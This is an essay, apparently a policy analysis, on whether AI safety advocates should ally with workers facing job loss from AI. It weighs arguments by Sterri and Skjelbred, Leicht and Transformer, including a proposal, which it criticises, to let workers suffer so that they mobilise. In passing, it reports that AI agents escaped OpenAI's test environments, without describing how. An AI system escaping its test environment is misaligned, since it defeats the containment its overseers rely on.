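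Events in 2026 suggest that accidents can prompt more political action than the paper expected. The escapes from OpenAI's test environments caused no catastrophe, but they led California to sue. Neither the escapes nor layoffs have led to a ban on frontier research.

### Should advocates let the harm happen?

If suffering mobilizes workers, policies that reduce it may prevent mobilization. Sterri and Skjelbred accept this implication, writing, "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They suggest that in the short run this may mean supporting faster automation and opposing policies that soften it, such as labor protections, taxes on the use of AI, and income transfers like a universal basic income.

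They grant that the strategy is ethically dubious but think it is better than exploiting accidents. They argue that society generally allows a firm to replace workers with machines if it gives the workers proper notice, largely because automation makes almost everyone better off in the long run.

That defense has two weaknesses. First, the firm wants to save money and causes hardship as a side effect, whereas an advocate who opposes severance pay so that people will get angry needs the hardship for the plan to work. Many moral traditions consider it worse to use someone's suffering as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Second, the appeal to long-run benefits is hard to reconcile with a plan to freeze the technology before most of those benefits arrive. That appeal is weakest for so-so automation, which produces few benefits.

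Sterri and Skjelbred also consider whether mass unemployment could raise the risk of catastrophe. Skilled people without work might misuse AI, voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, and tension between countries might grow. Evidence from Europe linking robots to support for the radical right gives some support to the concern about authoritarian leaders. They answer that advocates have to permit enough automation to alarm workers but not enough to cause chaos, which they say is easy for now because firms have adopted AI slowly. They don't explain how anyone would know when to stop automation or who could stop it.

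They argue against slowing automation down instead, saying that nobody can build a coalition for that before workers feel threatened, and that a ban on *using* AI would leave companies free to keep developing it. When the ban ended, much more capable systems would enter the economy all at once. This warning about a ban is reasonable, but it also applies to their own plan, because angry workers may well demand a ban on use without demanding limits on development.

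The strategy would also be hard to carry out. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that workers won't trust organizers who did nothing to prevent the layoffs. They imagine some safety advocates speeding up automation while others befriend the unions. They leave open whether this could stay secret, but publishing the idea has already made it public. Encode AI and the other safety groups that signed the AFL-CIO's letter in 2026 took the opposite approach and endorsed strong labor protections.

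Cappelen and colleagues want advocates to put more effort into changing policy once an accident has happened, and they point out that they never proposed causing or allowing accidents. Advocates could treat job loss the same way, by helping displaced workers while also organizing them. Sterri and Skjelbred may be right that help reduces anger, as the Pacific dockworkers' agreement suggests. But unions exist largely to win that kind of help, and they would be unlikely to ally with anyone who opposed it.

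### Leicht's three options

In *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, written in February 2025 just after the first AI agents went on sale, Leicht predicted that job loss would dominate AI policy. He argued that people notice unemployment, it affects how they vote, and politicians have slogans and bills ready for it. He noted that reporters repeatedly asked about jobs when OpenAI and its partners announced their Stargate data centers at the White House. He expected arguments about catastrophic risk or competition with China to struggle for press coverage and political attention. He saw three options for safety advocates.

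| Option | Possible gain | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally with workers and firms that AI threatens | Popular support for slowing AI down | Officials who favor AI stop listening |
| Ally with the people building AI | Influence over the current US government | A public backlash hits safety advocates too |
| Stay out of it | Access to both sides | No politician cares enough to fight for safety rules |

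A single safety group can also undermine the others' decision to stay out of the debate over job loss, because once it takes a side, opponents can call the whole field partisan.

The prediction that labor issues would crowd out everything else hasn't come true yet. Worker-protection bills have stalled in Congress, while two drafts on frontier safety have gone further. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments also suggest that people can worry about several harms from AI at once. But Leicht is concerned about the attention of legislators and journalists, which is more limited than people's capacity to worry. Senator Cruz, for example, postponed a session on AI legislation to work on child safety. If unemployment rose sharply, legislators could similarly set frontier rules aside to work on jobs.

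### Who would control the movement?

By September 2025 Leicht was arguing against deliberately building any popular AI safety movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht says that movements need simple, lasting demands, whereas good safety policy keeps changing with the technology. If campaigners had united around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, their demand would already have been unworkable. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move on from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expects that members would drift toward causes with visible results, such as jobs, the environment and hostility to technology companies.

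He also worries about appearances. Senators voted down the moratorium on state AI laws partly because they believed the opposition was genuine. If wealthy safety donors had organized it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, and he names labor and artists as possible subjects for them. So he objects more to a broad safety movement that adopts the job issue than to unions campaigning about AI.

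*Press Play To Continue* (Leicht, 2026) responds to Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill to halt data center construction. It argues that a coalition for a pause would include people worried about jobs, power bills, inequality and extinction, and that negotiators would trade away the last group's demands because that group is the smallest. That group's hardest demand to win is an international treaty, without which chips, money and engineers would move to countries that hadn't paused. Politicians who wanted a victory before the next primaries would pass an American pause and leave the treaty for later. Leicht thinks this would be worse than no pause, because AI development would resume in places where democratic governments have less influence over it.

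This dispute depends on whether an American-only pause would do good or harm, and how much compared with an international one. Suppose that joining the coalition adds two percentage points to the chance of an international pause and ten points to the chance of an American-only one. If the American-only pause does harm, joining is worthwhile only if that harm is less than a fifth of the international pause's benefit. If it does some good, joining is worthwhile however much it raises each chance.

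*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply from April 2026, takes the second view. It argues that some people who fear extinction would gladly accept the slowdown from a data center moratorium, even without the other measures. It also predicts that national security officials would oppose a one-sided pause, and that the president would veto it or negotiate an international one. Its main argument is that an anti-AI movement is coming whatever Leicht thinks, so safety advocates should get involved and steer it. A commenter added that the Sanders bill already addresses other countries by banning exports of advanced AI chips to those without comparable laws on safety, workers and the environment.

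Leicht answered below the post. He agrees that the movement is coming, but he thinks safety advocates could be strong enough to damage their own reputation and still too weak to steer the movement. He also argues that the post's argument requires security officials to be powerful enough to delay a popular pause but not to kill it. This objection is persuasive because the condition is quite specific. His point about reputation is less persuasive, since safety advocates have stood beside Sanders for most of 2026 and senators have still negotiated over a power to block unsafe models.

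### The case for a broad movement

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues the opposite, that AI safety needs partners to get onto the agenda at all. ("Normies" is slang for ordinary people.) In March a protest outside Anthropic's office against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Leicht fears that other issues will push safety aside, but on this view voters already put it last.

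Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organized groups that show up will shape the result. He thinks the people who suffer most from a technology fight hardest against it. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is most worried about extinction but says advocates have to take "side roads" through children's safety, data centers and jobs. The essay adds that people already resent a few rich companies making decisions for everyone else, and that loss of control is a natural extension of this.

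The last step in the argument, from resenting the power of AI companies to supporting safety rules, is the most useful and also the weakest. Someone who resents that power has a reason to want the government to inspect the companies' models. But higher taxes on the companies or breaking them up could satisfy that person equally well, and neither would make a model easier to control.

The essay also goes too far in saying that relying on well-connected experts isn't working. Experts shaped California's frontier safety law, and New York passed one as well, without a mass movement behind either. Experts have had less influence at the federal level, where no frontier safety law has passed.

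Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (November 2025) considers climate activism as a model. Climate groups disagree about tactics, but Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab says they hold together because they all want to slow and reverse warming. Hollywood writers, neighbors of a data center and researchers who fear superintelligence share no such goal, though Rogers thinks they might develop one by meeting regularly. So far their best shared goal has been stopping Congress from overriding state laws. Leicht accepts this in *Seductive Salience* (2026), saying that broad public anger works very well for preventing things but badly for writing precise rules.

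A broad movement also attracts people its organizers can't control. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and the man police arrested had reportedly posted in the online chat of PauseAI, a campaign group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had warned that opponents would use such associations against every safety organization. Transformer instead argues that angry people need organized politics as an outlet. The expert groups are nervous. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips spread of him saying that a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words.

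### Workplace rules don't reach model training

In making this objection, Leicht told ChinaTalk that if unemployment reached 10%, governments would surely pause the *deployment* of AI, but he doubts that they would pause its development. Voters would be upset that AI systems were everywhere, so politicians would limit their spread. Companies could still build better models and use them internally, which is where he thinks the most frightening risks arise.

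The best reply is that a law stopping employers from replacing staff with AI would cut some of the revenue that developers need to persuade investors to fund the next model. A limit across the whole economy could slow training considerably, while one that covered only call centers in one state would hardly matter. Even under the broader limit, developers would still sell tools that assist workers and could still use their own models for research.

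Limits on data centers affect AI training more directly than workplace rules do. Platformer (2026) cites a Data Center Watch analysis that found opposition had delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) treats these fights as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI, including its effect on jobs. If Brookings is right, fear of job loss is already slowing the growth of computing power, although developers may build delayed projects elsewhere. The objection therefore applies to the workplace rules that unions have won so far, but not to every demand that fear of job loss could lead to.

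### The backlash comes too late

Developers can build a dangerous model long before most employers have reorganized their work around it. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that this is unlikely, because training costs so much that companies have to prove a business case at each stage by selling products that automate work. They therefore expect automation to come before dangerous models.

Investors pay for expected profits as well as present ones, so companies have raised very large sums while AI's measured effect on employment is still small. Their agents have already escaped from test environments. Sterri and Skjelbred's argument needed large job losses to come first, and they haven't. Expected job loss might still mobilize people in time, but most Americans already expect AI to reduce jobs, and few of them vote on the issue.

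Workers may also lose power as AI improves. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a forum post about unionizing AI companies, argued that a strike threatens an employer less as machines take over more of the work. The commenter also thought political momentum would probably build too slowly if AI advanced fast, which is when the risk is greatest. Another commenter had found AI companies' employees less worried about safety than their managers.

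The better reply is that advocates need only some organized support, not a finished movement, when an accident or a sudden round of layoffs makes politicians look for legislation to pass. This is a reason to build relationships with unions now rather than wait for mass unemployment.

### Bad chatbots make warnings sound like hype

This objection applies most directly to AI that does its job badly. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht observes that the critics most inclined to worry about AI also tend to be the most receptive to the idea that it is a scam. Skeptical audiences are easier to convince that rich men are wasting water and power on a useless product than that the product is impressive and dangerous. A movement that recruits with jokes about chatbots will attract people who find the idea of losing control of AI absurd.

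A more careful version of the skeptical view accepts that AI is useful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to have large effects, but think people can and should keep control of it without drastic policies. A call agent who agreed with them could support strict rules on layoffs and see no need to limit AI research.

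The best reply is that AI systems need testing because a company can be careless with a weak system or a powerful one, an argument unions could already make. This gives much less support to a ban on research, since people who think AI is feeble have no reason to fear a stronger version. In the German survey, people who doubted AI's usefulness were more afraid of losing control, which suggests that the objection is weaker than it sounds, but nobody has tested it directly.

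Advocates also have to decide whether to repeat false claims that help their cause. Masley, a blogger sympathetic to AI safety, thinks the data center backlash is a good opportunity to interest more people in AI but is unlikely to help safety by itself. He argues against promoting the bad statistics that drive much of the backlash. Safety advocates ask the public to believe experts about a danger it can't yet see, so false claims about water or layoffs could hurt them more than they would hurt a local campaign.

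### Safety becomes a partisan cause

People who warn about polarization usually cite climate policy. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the climate cause had become polarized in the United States and that AI safety must avoid this at all costs. Unions mostly support Democrats, so an alliance with them could lead Republicans to treat rules on frontier AI as a union demand. Leicht adds that moderates keep their distance from ideas that start at a party's edge. Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman were among the moderates who rejected the Sanders moratorium, and critics called it "idiocy" within hours.

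Job loss is less partisan than the unions, though. Warner had worked with the Republican Josh Hawley on the bill to count AI layoffs, and Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* quotes Hawley putting the loss of paying jobs "at the top of the list" of AI's risks. A reader commenting on Transformer argues that a purely left-wing movement can't influence a right-wing administration, but that the populist right would be horrified by a future in which people live on government payments and can't improve their lives through work. Neither party could easily claim an alliance that included both Hawley and the unions as its own.

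A coalition of the two causes might also have too little in common to agree on a law. Understanding AI notes that the groups hostile to the industry disagree about what the threat is. Leicht predicts that moderates will take up the popular worry about jobs and drop the strange one about extinction, and Warner's record is an example. But Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, none of them from their party's populist wing, took up catastrophic risk without mentioning jobs. That weakens both Leicht's prediction and the case that AI safety needs the job issue to reach centrists.

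### A productivity boom dissolves the coalition

If AI stops being so-so, customers get better service, prices fall, and union pension funds gain from their technology shares, so anger that depended on bad AI would fade. Leicht gives a reason to doubt this. The benefits of a technology with many uses appear as slightly higher growth, which few people would credit to AI, while everyone can see a closed office. But he also thinks the public's general mood about the economy will largely decide how strongly people want action on AI. In a boom, people might still dislike AI but no longer care enough to vote on it.

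Better AI could also displace workers much faster. Customers would then stop complaining about bad service just as workers complained more about losing their jobs, and Sterri and Skjelbred's condition of rapid displacement might finally be met. A coalition built on complaints about bad service would have to focus on job losses instead, and it would lose some of its public support.

How much a boom matters depends on what the coalition has won by then. Sterri and Skjelbred say that a research ban needs political urgency, or a moral consensus, that lasts as long as the ban does. Every year of growth in a country without the ban would make that urgency or consensus harder to sustain. A law that requires testing needs much less public support to last. Once the government has funded an agency to enforce it and companies are used to complying, the law can survive years of public indifference, because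 opponents have to assemble a majority to repeal it.

### When each side would be right

Sterri and Skjelbred would be right if AI displaced millions of people within a few years, in the United States and China as well as Europe, and before anyone built a system that could escape control. Workers would also have to demand limits on training even if governments offered them money or limits on deployment instead. Slow, uneven displacement by mediocre systems meets none of these conditions, except perhaps that it leaves more time before anyone builds one that could escape control.

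Transformer's contributors would be right if groups that join over jobs keep asking for rules on frontier AI once bargaining begins. It would be strong evidence for their view if a union turned down a good deal on layoffs because the deal had no testing requirement. They would also be right if politicians refused to act on catastrophic risk without public pressure, since a small expert lobby can't match the industry's money.

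Leicht would be right if a one-country pause did serious harm, if the important rules were too technical for a mass campaign, and if legislators and companies agreed on them while the public was paying attention to something else. The last condition depends partly on the industry. He concedes that if companies refuse every compromise, advocates have a rational motive to raise public anger, regardless of how that affects the quality of the resulting law.
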